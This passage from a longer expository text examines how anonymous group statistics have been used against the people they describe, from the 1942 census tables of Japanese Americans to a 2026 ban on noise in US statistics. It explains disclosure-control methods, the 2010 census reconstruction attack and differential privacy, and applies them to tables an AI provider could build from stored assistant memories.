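Some groups have a long history of making collective decisions and representatives with recognised authority. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles apply to data about Indigenous peoples, their lands and their resources, whether or not the data identifies anyone.

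Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to govern it. Those who use the data are responsible for showing how it supports the peoples' self-determination. The ethics principle is that Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses. The alliance wrote the principles partly in response to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles make sharing easier but don't address who has the power to decide on it.

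A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough for such a group. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins, which mattered even to members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the samples.

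Under the CARE principles, a provider that wanted to estimate alcohol problems on a reservation from assistant memories would first go to the tribe's government. The government could refuse, or agree on condition that its own health service received the results. This approach handles several of the hard cases better than the philosophical theories do, because the tribe knows it exists as a group, has a procedure for settling disagreements, and can weigh the risk of stigma against the chance of better services. The procedure can still fail some members, as in the case of domestic violence.

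The CARE principles by themselves do not bind companies, and it can be unclear whose authority applies. Most Native Americans live outside reservations, so a provider's estimate for a city like Phoenix might include members of dozens of tribes. Users who are in debt and distrust the courts have no government of their own that a provider could consult. A debt charity or a regulator could speak for them, but these users would not have chosen it and could not vote it out.

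## When accurate tables were used against the people they described

In 1942 the US government removed more than 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes, mostly on the West Coast, and confined them in camps. The Census Bureau helped by giving the Army tables of where they lived, which contained no names but were detailed enough to show which neighbourhoods to search. In 2002 and 2003 the Bureau made tables of Arab Americans for customs officials. Nobody has shown that these harmed anyone, but they started a dispute among statisticians about whether an anonymous count can be too dangerous to hand over. An AI provider could make similar counts from the memories its assistant stores about users.

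### The detriment rule and its removal

The 1929 census law allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics. The Bureau could not publish anything that identified a person or business, and only its sworn employees could see individual forms. Congress also made a broader promise that nobody would use census information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". Information can be used to harm people without identifying them, so this promise could in principle cover tables as well as individual forms.

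*Discussion*, a 2006 commentary by the historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer, describes how the government removed these protections. At first the Bureau defended them. It repeatedly refused to give the FBI information about people under investigation, including one Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment that would have given them access to individual records. The Bureau's director opposed it, and the administration dropped it early in 1940, partly because it might have discouraged people from answering that year's census.

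That director had to retire a year later, and his successor, J.C. Capt, wanted the change. In 1941, Capt supported a bill that passed the Senate but stalled in the House. A few days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, he proposed an executive order to bypass the law. When that failed too, he arranged for an amendment to a war-powers bill. The Second War Powers Act became law in late March 1942 and let other war agencies obtain confidential census records.

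### The tables of Japanese Americans

The Bureau began supplying tables before the new law was in place. Three weeks before Pearl Harbor, the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter asked in a memo for the 1940 census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" (quoted in Anderson and Seltzer, 2023, *Before Pearl Harbor*). The Bureau issued the first of a series of special releases two days after the attack.

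*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that the Bureau then provided more detailed figures. In January 1942 it gave the military authorities counts by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

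Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explains the value of such figures in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. The figures showed officials which blocks were much more likely to have Japanese American residents. If the census had counted 80 people on a block and only 70 reported for removal, officials would also know that about ten were missing.

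Whether the tables broke the detriment rule depends on what "information" meant. If it meant only a person's own answers, the Bureau stayed within the law. Fienberg, in *Discussion*, calls the Bureau's conduct unethical by today's standards but accepts that it did not directly break the confidentiality law. If "information" included tables made from those answers, the Bureau seems to have broken the rule, because the tables helped remove people from their homes. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that most people now seemed to agree that the Bureau had violated at least the spirit of its promises.

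Seltzer and Anderson also found that ideology seemed a less decisive motive than bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal in the twentieth-century cases they had studied, most of which were connected with the Holocaust. Capt's instructions to Dedrick in March 1942 are consistent with this. He told Dedrick not to let old Bureau habits hamper him and reminded him that the Bureau should receive public recognition for its work.

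In a separate event, on 4 August 1943, the Treasury secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked the Census Bureau for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. This was legal under the Second War Powers Act, and Congress restored confidentiality in 1947. The records don't show a similar release for any other part of the country. The Army had carried out the mass removal on the West Coast before the 1943 request, so this release cannot explain how it found people there.

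### The tables of Arab Americans

In July 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, obtained documents about the later tables through a freedom of information request. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes two of them. The first, from August 2002, listed cities with at least 10,000 residents of whom at least 1,000 were of Arab ancestry. The second, from December 2003, ran to more than a thousand pages. It gave counts by ZIP code for people of Egyptian, Iraqi, Jordanian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Palestinian and Syrian ancestry, and for two general categories. Both tables were estimates, because the 2000 census asked only a sample of households about ancestry.

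The customs service requested both tables, the second after it had become part of the new Department of Homeland Security. In April 2004 a Bureau analyst asked what the department was doing with the ZIP code figures. A customs official replied that population figures would help it choose languages for the airport signs that told travellers to report the currency they carried.

The explanation did not convince critics. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, question why airport signs would require ZIP codes or figures for cities without airports. They also cite a census finding that 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. A joint statement published by the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee (ADC) pointed out that a sign in Arabic doesn't depend on whether local residents are Lebanese or Egyptian.

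In August 2004, Clemetson reported in *Coalition Seeks Action on Shared Data on Arab-Americans* that the customs commissioner, Robert Bonner, said his agency had sought similar data on other ethnic groups. EPIC found no indication of this in the documents. Bonner also told Arab American groups that his agency had never used, shared or kept the information. If that is true, the tables did no direct harm, but they also weren't used for the signs.

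The Bureau said in its defence that it had only rearranged public data. According to its director, a junior customs employee had tried to make the tables on the Bureau's website, failed, and asked a junior Bureau employee for help. Taipei Times' *US Arabs express concern over use of census figures* (2004) reports that Hermann Habermann, the deputy director, said the Bureau had to provide information to other federal agencies and lacked the authority to decide what each one received.

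### The policy changes of 2004

Customs changed its rules first. From August 2004, its requests to the Bureau for sensitive information, such as ancestry, needed an assistant commissioner's approval and had to be reasonably related to the agency's mission.

The Bureau introduced its own interim policy. El-Badry and Swanson write that the Bureau would no longer help law enforcement or intelligence agencies with tables of sensitive populations. Habermann, in *Rejoinder*, describes a weaker policy, under which senior staff had to approve any request that came from such an agency or concerned a sensitive population. His version is probably right, because an Asian American legal group also treated the policy as a review in a September 2004 letter, which El-Badry and Swanson reprint. The group complained that the policy lacked strong guidelines and a presumption against sharing.

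In November 2004 an official advisory committee called for policies to stop the Bureau from preparing special tables of racial and ethnic groups when the tables could cause harm or reduce public confidence. The following March, the Bureau appointed its first chief privacy officer, as the committee had suggested.

The review did not last because, Habermann explains, the Bureau had no authority to refuse a request for being sensitive and could not find defensible criteria for doing so. He also doubted that a statistical agency should decide who receives data that identifies nobody. Under the policy that replaced the review, the Bureau publishes the subject of each custom table and the name of the customer. This policy would not have stopped the Arab American tables, but the public could have learned about them without a campaign group's records request.

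### Macro, meso and micro data

Confidentiality law usually protects records about individuals and leaves tables largely unrestricted. Seltzer and Anderson think this two-way division overlooks the kind of data that the Bureau supplied in January 1942, so they divide data into three classes.

Macro data are totals for a large area, such as a country or state. A government can use them to plan a policy or make propaganda, but they are little help in finding anyone. Micro data are records about individuals, such as a list of names and addresses. Meso data are tables or maps for areas so small that someone can use them to locate a vulnerable group and act against it.

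Whether a table is meso data depends on the size of the area, how the group is spread across it, and what someone intends to do. Seltzer and Anderson point out that a single count for a small village may be enough to guide an operation, whereas officials in a large city would need figures by ward or block. A count of 500 people in a town is of little use for finding them if they live all over it, but may be enough if they all live around one temple.

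Seltzer and Anderson want separate rules for meso data because such tables have often accompanied serious abuses. In Rwanda, local offices sent the capital monthly reports that counted the people in each area by ethnicity, along with lists of individuals. The organisers of the 1994 genocide used information from this system to plan killings. The usual technical protections for tables are designed to prevent a different harm, the exposure of one person's answers. A count of 80 Japanese American residents on a block is large enough to hide each person's answers, but a count that large also helps a search party choose where to look.

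### Habermann's defence and the replies

Habermann defended the Bureau in a 2006 article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, arguing that the law protects each person's answers and that the Bureau had not broken it in either case. Critics objected that a table could still harm a group, but he did not think a statistical agency could decide what to publish on that basis. Governments use statistics to decide who receives money and who bears costs, so almost any useful figure will help some people and hurt others. An agency that withheld every figure that might hurt a group would have little left to publish.

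He also appealed to the common good, which he defined as the good of all citizens, not only of a ruler or class. A statistical agency is part of the government and subject to its laws. *Discussion* (Trewin, 2006) quotes him as writing that the common good "may negate the particular good of the statistical agency and/or particular groups". He described the removal of Japanese Americans as what the government understood to be the common good in 1942, which is not the same as saying that the government was right.

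Anderson and Seltzer accept that ordinary statistics create winners and losers. If a town loses part of a grant because its population has fallen, the statisticians have done nothing wrong. But the Army used block counts to remove people from their homes, not to distribute gains and losses. In Anderson and Seltzer's view, such uses turn a statistical system into a surveillance system and treat everyone of a certain ancestry as potentially disloyal.

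They also object that Habermann seems to let whoever is in charge define the common good. In 1942, even government officials disagreed about mass removal. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, thought nobody had made the security case for it, and an experienced naval intelligence officer saw no need for it. A federal commission later concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Capt had also campaigned to weaken the Bureau's confidentiality, so the Bureau was not merely following orders.

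This answer seems convincing about 1942, but it is less helpful for deciding on a new request. Anderson and Seltzer concede that "targeting" is hard to define, and reply that "urban" and "employed" are too. The comparison is not quite fair, because a statistician can apply a definition of "urban" to the data, whereas targeting depends on what the recipient intends, and the recipient may say the table is for airport signs.

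Trewin, a former head of Australia's statistical office, suggests that an agency decide in advance how much detail to publish on each subject, whoever asks. Australia, for example, does not release religion or ethnicity for its smallest census areas. If the Bureau had followed such a rule in 2000, customs could not have obtained the ZIP code table from the website either. The rule can also disadvantage the groups themselves, because ethnic organisations are often keen users of detailed figures, so Trewin would consult them before setting the limit.

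Prewitt, in *Statistics in the National Interest*, agrees with Habermann that group harm cannot be the test for releasing data, but he would have refused the customs request because of what he calls mission harm. A census depends on millions of people choosing to cooperate, and Arab Americans and other wary groups might stop. In 2000 he apologised for the Bureau's part in the wartime removal, partly to keep minority organisations' support for that year's census. El-Badry and Swanson also fear lower response rates but do not measure any effect of the 2004 disclosure.

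Fienberg would have told customs where to find the public file and suggested that there were better sources for choosing airport signs. Customs might then have made the table itself, but the Bureau would not have taken part. A careful reply cannot solve the problem Clark raises in *Discussion*, which is that the Bureau had settled its plans for collecting and publishing ancestry data before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it had no reason to expect the consequences for Arab Americans.

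In his rejoinder, Habermann conceded that he could imagine a director refusing to release anonymous data if the controversy would endanger the census, and he wrote that leaders "cannot ultimately use the law as an inviolable shield". By then, he and his critics disagreed more about who should decide, and by what test, than about whether an agency may ever refuse.

### Three tables from assistant memories

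Suppose a provider labels users whose memories suggest that they are worried about their immigration papers. It could present the result in three ways.

| Imagined table | Class | What a hostile official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with this worry in the whole country, by month | Macro | Argue for a crackdown, but not find anyone |
| Estimated number of residents with this worry in each neighbourhood | Meso | Choose where to send officers |
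| One row per account, with the label and a rough location | Micro | Look for particular people |

The neighbourhood table would help the official because people in similar circumstances often live near one another. Imagine a city of one million people in which 10,000 have the worry. Half of them live in four neighbourhoods of 5,000 residents each, and the others are spread evenly over the rest of the city. One resident in four has the worry in those neighbourhoods, compared with about one in 200 elsewhere. Officers could find half the people they wanted by searching the four neighbourhoods, which hold 2% of the population, and they would find people who had never used the assistant. They would also search the 15,000 residents there who don't have the worry.

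The classification fits these tables well when the provider passes them to someone else, but it is less useful for judging what the provider can do with its own data. The Army needed block counts because it had to go to people's homes. A provider already holds the individual records and can reach its users through the assistant, so it could treat worried users differently without a table.

A census is also compulsory and counts nearly everyone. Because people have no right to refuse, the state has a special duty not to use their answers against them. Assistant users can't make quite the same complaint, because they chose the product, but their neighbours who don't use it made no such choice and can. The provider's figures would also be less accurate than a census, so a search based on them would miss some people and wrongly pick out others.

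In some ways a provider's records are more like a population register, which follows named people continuously, than a census taken every ten years. The Netherlands had completed such a register before the German occupation, and officials adapted it to list Jews. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Many things could explain the differences between countries, but within the Netherlands, Jewish refugees had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Avoiding a list of individuals can save a person's life, but her street would still be counted in a neighbourhood table.

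Prewitt's argument about mission harm applies to companies too, since people may leave an assistant they no longer trust. But the risk of losing users restrains a provider only if users find out. EPIC discovered the Arab American tables because federal agencies must answer freedom of information requests. A private company has no such duty, although a request to an agency that received its tables might still reveal them.

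Assistant memories differ from a census most in what people have disclosed. A census form asks a short list of questions that anyone can read beforehand, and the US census does not ask about religion. People tell an assistant about debts, illnesses and fears that no census would cover. Seltzer and Anderson say the ultimate safeguard is not to collect dangerous information, and the Dutch removed religion from their census and their register after the war. Anthropic takes a similar precaution by keeping religion and ethnicity out of Claude's memory by default. But persecutors do not always choose the expected categories, and some have targeted city dwellers or the educated. A provider could search old notes for a category that nobody had in mind when the assistant wrote them, whereas a census office can only tabulate answers to the questions it asked.

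## How census agencies limit what their tables disclose

US law makes it a crime to publish census figures that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's answers. Readers can often work out one person's answers by combining several tables or adding local knowledge, so statistical agencies alter or withhold some figures before publication. This practice, called disclosure control, protects individual answers but protects groups much less, as the Army's use of block counts in 1942 showed.

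One example can illustrate all four main methods. Suppose a census office counts the unemployed foreign-born residents of three villages, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has only one foreign-born resident, and he is unemployed. If the office published the true count of 1, his neighbours would learn that he has no job.

### Suppression

Suppression means withholding a figure, usually because it is based on too few people. For example, an agency might publish no count below 5. The Census Bureau has printed a "D" in its economic census tables in place of figures that would reveal an individual business's data.

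| Village | True count | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | D |
| Birch | 14 | 14 |
| Cedar | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

A neighbour can still work out Alder's withheld figure by subtraction (40 − 14 − 25 = 1). The office therefore has to withhold a second figure, such as Birch's 14, even though that figure would be safe to publish on its own. The neighbour would then know only that Alder and Birch have 15 between them. Statisticians call withholding the second figure complementary suppression. It becomes harder when the same people appear in many tables, because each new total gives readers another subtraction to try.

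### Coarsening

Coarsening means publishing less detail. Mather (2026), in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*, lists rounding, merging small areas and giving ranges instead of exact counts.

| Village | True count | Rounded to the nearest 5 | Alder and Birch merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 0 | 15 (both villages) |
| Birch | 14 | 15 | |
| Cedar | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the rounded figures, the neighbour can't tell whether Alder's true count is 0 or 1. The merged figure hides it too, as long as no other table gives Birch separately. If the office publishes figures for a school district that covers only Birch, the neighbour can subtract 14 from 15 and learn that Alder's count is 1. An agency that publishes thousands of tables has to check all of them for such overlaps, and outsiders may hold figures the agency doesn't know about.

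### The brewery example

In the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data*, former Census Bureau economist Nathan Goldschlag uses breweries to show how a published total can expose a single firm. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn the size of the competitor's. Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency* (2026) extends the example to show that coarsening, or publishing less detailed figures, can fail even when every figure covers two firms.

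The county in her version has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, so suppose anyone can look up how many people they employ. The agency publishes the total staff of each town's beer businesses and the county's totals for brewing and for bottling, but no figure for any single firm. The staff numbers here are invented.

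| | Brewing | Bottling | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 62 (public) | 24 (secret) | 86 |
| South Bend | 41 (secret) | 15 (public) | 56 |
| Published total | 103 | 39 | 142 |

A reader who knows that the North Bend brewery has 62 workers can subtract them from the town's 86 to get the bottler's 24, and from the county's 103 brewery workers to get the South Bend brewery's 41. One public figure is enough to reveal all the others. The town totals and the industry totals both add up to 142, so the four totals contain only three independent facts, and the public figure supplies the fourth.

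Rounding gives only limited protection. If the agency rounded the four totals to the nearest 10, South Bend's total of 60 could be anything from 55 to 64. Subtracting the public bottler's 15 workers leaves 40 to 49 for the secret brewery. The brewing total of 100 could be anything from 95 to 104, and subtracting 62 leaves 33 to 42. Only 40, 41 and 42 fall in both ranges.

A table of assistant memories can fail in the same way. Suppose one teacher and one nurse in each of two villages use an assistant, and the provider counts how many of the four have a memory about debt. To avoid reporting a figure about one person, it gives a total for each village, combining the occupations, and a total for each occupation, combining the villages.

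| | Teacher | Nurse | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | ? | ? | 1 |
| Birch | ? | ? | 1 |
| Published total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Either Alder's teacher and Birch's nurse have the debt memories, or Alder's nurse and Birch's teacher do. If Alder's teacher checks her own memories and finds nothing about debt, she knows that Alder's nurse and Birch's teacher have them. She needs no outside register, because her own entry serves the same purpose as the public company. A provider would probably withhold totals this small, but larger totals can also reveal information about one person if a reader can find two that cover the same people except for that person.

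### Swapping

In swapping, an agency exchanges records between places before it makes any tables. The Census Bureau relied on this method for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, pairing households that shared key characteristics. In the village example, the office might exchange the Alder man's household with one of the same size in Cedar.

| Village | True count | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 0 |
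| Birch | 14 | 14 |
| Cedar | 25 | 26 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The total remains correct, but the neighbours would wrongly conclude that the man has a job. If they know about the swapping, they can't be sure whether he does, though they have little reason for doubt if swapping is rare. An agency that wants accurate tables will swap few households, so a reader who ignores the swapping will usually be right.

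### Noise infusion

Noise infusion means randomly altering data or results before publishing them. The June 2026 order, discussed below, defines it as adding random values, and the Census Bureau counts swapping as a form of it. In the simplest version, an agency adds a small random number to each count.

| Village | True count | Random change | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | +2 | 3 |
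| Birch | 14 | −1 | 13 |
| Cedar | 25 | +1 | 26 |
| Total | 40 | −1 | 39 |

Subtraction now gives 39 − 13 − 26 = 0, which is wrong, and the neighbour can't tell by how much. The method fails if the office draws new random numbers each time someone requests the same table, because a reader can request it many times and average the results.

For some business statistics, the Census Bureau multiplies each firm's employment by a random number close to 1. Goldschlag explains that in a county with 20 breweries the increases and decreases largely cancel out, so the total is nearly right. With only five or ten firms, the published figure can be less accurate. Differential privacy, which the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the odds of a published result.

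### Rebuilding records from tables

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the whole confidential file rather than a single figure, as in the attacks described so far. Each published count gives an equation that the underlying records must satisfy, and with enough equations, only one set of records may satisfy them all.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried this on the Census Bureau's tables. Their simplest case is a census block (the smallest census area) in Yankton, South Dakota.

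| 2010 table | What it shows for the block |
|---|---|
| Race | One resident, who is White |
| Sex by age, White residents | One man aged 25 to 29 |
| Ethnicity by race | Nobody Hispanic |

No single table gives this man's full census record, but the tables together do. Larger blocks need software that searches for whole-number counts of each kind of person that match every table. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fits its tables. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives there can learn from the tables that his record lists him as White and non-Hispanic.

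The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, and the researchers used about 5 billion of them. They also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. An outsider can do the same calculation without confidential data, and so can tell which solutions are certain. This test used 38 age groups, with single years only up to 21. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could have been wrong.

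They rebuilt the file in which the Bureau had already swapped records, but the swapping made little difference because that file still matched people's original answers in 96.4% of cases. The reconstructed records matched the original answers for 91.9% of people when ages were grouped, and for 46.6% when the exact age had to match.

Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers simulated an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker finds the record on each person's block with the same sex and age, and reads off the race and ethnicity. With commercial lists from around 2010, which were often wrong or out of date, the attacker was right for 41.2% of the people matched. With an accurate list, which the researchers took from the census itself, the attacker was right for 77.9%.

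### Whether guessing would have done as well

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) criticised an earlier account of this work for not saying how many reconstructed records would match real people by chance. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of the records matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. To estimate the chance rate, they filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimated chance rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

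They also argued that an intruder couldn't tell the right matches from the wrong ones. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) cites Muralidhar's related argument that many different sets of records fit the tables, so any one solution is effectively a random choice.

The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers both points for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution. Abowd and colleagues also object to how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. If a block has one woman aged 34 and three of the random guesses are women aged 34, Ruggles and Van Riper count all three as matches, but the Bureau's method lets each real person match only once. Exact age was also a poor test because most block tables gave adults' ages only in ranges. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves note that anyone can rearrange the main table into individual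 records that are nearly perfect except for exact ages.

The most important point in Abowd and colleagues' reply is that an inference breaches confidentiality only if it depends on the person's own answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so guessing that a particular resident is White will nearly always be right, even if she never answered the census. That guess is not a breach under this definition. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right nine times out of ten but wrong about the Asian resident. Reconstruction can reveal her race, but only because she answered the census, so that inference would count as a breach.

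They therefore looked separately at people who differed from the most common race or ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with only one solution. The figures are the share of matched people whose race and ethnicity the attacker got right.

| People and method | Commercial list | Accurate list |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
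| Everyone: guessing the block's commonest answer | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Most exposed people: reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most exposed people: guessing the block's commonest answer | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the national match rate proves little, since guessing beats reconstruction when the attacker has only commercial lists. But the national rate doesn't show how well the attack works on the roughly 3.4 million people at greatest risk. An attacker with an accurate list correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million of them, compared with 560,000 for an attacker with commercial lists.

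Intruders may have little reason to try. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census contains little that an intruder couldn't find more easily elsewhere. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of US census confidentiality, reports no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. The lack of documented cases is only moderately reassuring, because successful attackers might keep quiet.

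### Why the Bureau changed its method for 2020

The Bureau had never considered the swapped file safe to publish. When it released public samples of individual records from the same census, it included only a tenth of people and named no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. But because individual records could be reconstructed from its tables, the tables had released much of the same information about everyone, block by block.

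Abowd and colleagues ran the same attack on versions of the 2010 data protected by other methods. The table shows the attack's success rate against the most exposed people.

| Protection | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping as in 2010 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 97–98% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 76–78% |
| Differential privacy, as used in 2020 | 22% |
| For comparison: guessing in proportion to the block's make-up | 20–21% |

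The 5% test protected privacy slightly less well than the real 2010 swapping, probably because the Bureau had concentrated its swaps on unusual households and small blocks. Swapping half of all homes still let the attacker be right three times out of four, and it made most statistics far less accurate than differential privacy did.

Suppression would have removed too much data. Under the 1980 census rules, the Census Bureau would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts. Even that would not have guaranteed protection, because the rules did not include complementary suppression, which withholds additional data so that readers cannot work out the suppressed values from the published ones.

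All the researchers were Bureau employees or contractors at the time, and they were testing a system the Bureau had already chosen. Still, they published their code and enough public data for others to repeat the reconstruction. Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, also argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy for a practical reason: it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

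Many users disliked the resulting tables. The new system added random error to every population count below the state level, so users now had to treat census counts as estimates. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that the added error would harm social, economic and health research. The Bureau cautioned in 2021 that children might appear to live alone in some blocks. Swapping had put errors in the older tables too, but Desfontaines argues that those errors had been easier to ignore.

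Some objections were political. Dwork quotes the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director. The group complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Dwork points out that the law requires the Bureau to keep that information confidential.

### The order of June 2026

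On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, which applies to its two statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ranks coarsening first among the methods for limiting disclosure. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would make a product much less accurate or usable. They may not use noise infusion.

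The order gives accuracy as its reason. It makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, to be balanced with confidentiality, and declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies. It does not explain why rounded or missing figures would be more accurate than noisy ones. Existing law still requires the Census Bureau to prevent readers from identifying anyone's answers, but the bureau has fewer ways to do it.

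There is a reasonable case for some change. Readers can see that a rounded figure is imprecise, but a count of 14 published as 13 after noise is added looks exact. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics were accurate and trustworthy. Goldschlag, who worked on the reconstruction experiment and opposes the order, agrees that agencies are often too cautious, but his example involves coarsening and suppression. In 2022 the Bureau planned to round wages and withhold more place names in records from a monthly survey, but dropped the plan after users objected.

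Critics argue that the order will make the statistics less useful, less safe or both. The experiment on the 2010 census supports them, because reconstruction worked even though those tables already grouped adults' ages. Coarsening could prevent reconstruction only by removing much more detail. Dwork adds that the ban covers differential privacy and long-established methods, including swapping and the noise that has protected a set of quarterly workforce statistics since 2002. Mather reports that several professional associations have called on the department to rescind the order.

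They also object to how the department made the decision. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the order bypassed the public and expert review that usually comes before such a large change in method. Dwork considers the order politically motivated. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that bureau officials deny this.

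### Effects so far

The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 census tables remain as they are. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. The Bureau's staff can still use noise in journal articles and working papers if they state that the views are their own.

The American Community Survey, which collects detailed information about households every year, is harder to adapt. In August 2026 the Census Bureau said it was researching new methods for the survey and would complete the change by 2029. The same month, APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from an association of data users, reported that the survey's one-year figures were delayed indefinitely and that its five-year figures would be affected in 2026. According to the paper, rural areas will probably lose the most data. In Kansas,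 for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be difficult to publish.

Reports conflict on how much data will disappear. Bureau leaders answered questions about the order at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August. Talking Points Memo, relying on attendees' notes, reported that the leaders had confirmed the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reported from the same session that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Both reports could be right if the Bureau keeps each product but drops some of its tables.

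The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census, but it now intends to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments before choosing its methods. APDU also cites reports that officials have used the order to justify not collecting some demographic information in 2030.

The August plan did not specify how coarse the new tables would be. In September, North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, noted that the order had left most implementation decisions open. The trial data should show how much detail the Bureau can publish for small places without adding noise.

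### How England and Wales add noise

For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the UK's Office for National Statistics swapped some household records between areas, and it makes small random changes to the counts in its tables.

The ONS uses a "cell key" method to prevent readers from averaging the noise away. It gives each person's record a fixed random number. When someone requests a table, software combines the numbers of the people in each cell and uses the result to look up a small change to the count, which may be zero. The same group of people always produces the same change, so if Birch's 14 becomes 13 once, it will be 13 every time.

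Two cells that differ by one person can receive different changes, which makes subtraction unreliable. If Alder and Birch together have 15 people and Birch has 14, the published figures might be 15 and 13, or 14 and 14. The drawback is that rows don't always add up to their totals, and the same total can differ slightly from one table to another.

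## What differential privacy protects and what it leaves exposed

The random changes in the English and Welsh tables make subtraction unreliable. Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used in 2020, provides a way to decide how much randomness is enough by setting a numerical limit on how much one person's data can change the odds of a result. Because this limit applies to one person at a time, a table can protect everyone counted in it and still show which town has the most debt.

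### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness along the way, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The condition must hold in both directions, since either dataset can be D. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so a result that had a 10% chance without a woman's data has at most about an 11% chance with it. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7, and the 10% could become 27%. At ε = 5, the factor is 148, which is hardly a limit, since a result with a 0.5% chance could become 74% likely.

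No exact count can meet this condition. If 6,000 people have a trait, an exact procedure is certain to publish 6,000, but it would never publish that number if one of them were missing. Rounding and suppression also fail, because one person can change a rounded figure from 10 to 15 or bring a count up to the threshold for publication.

### Adding noise to a count

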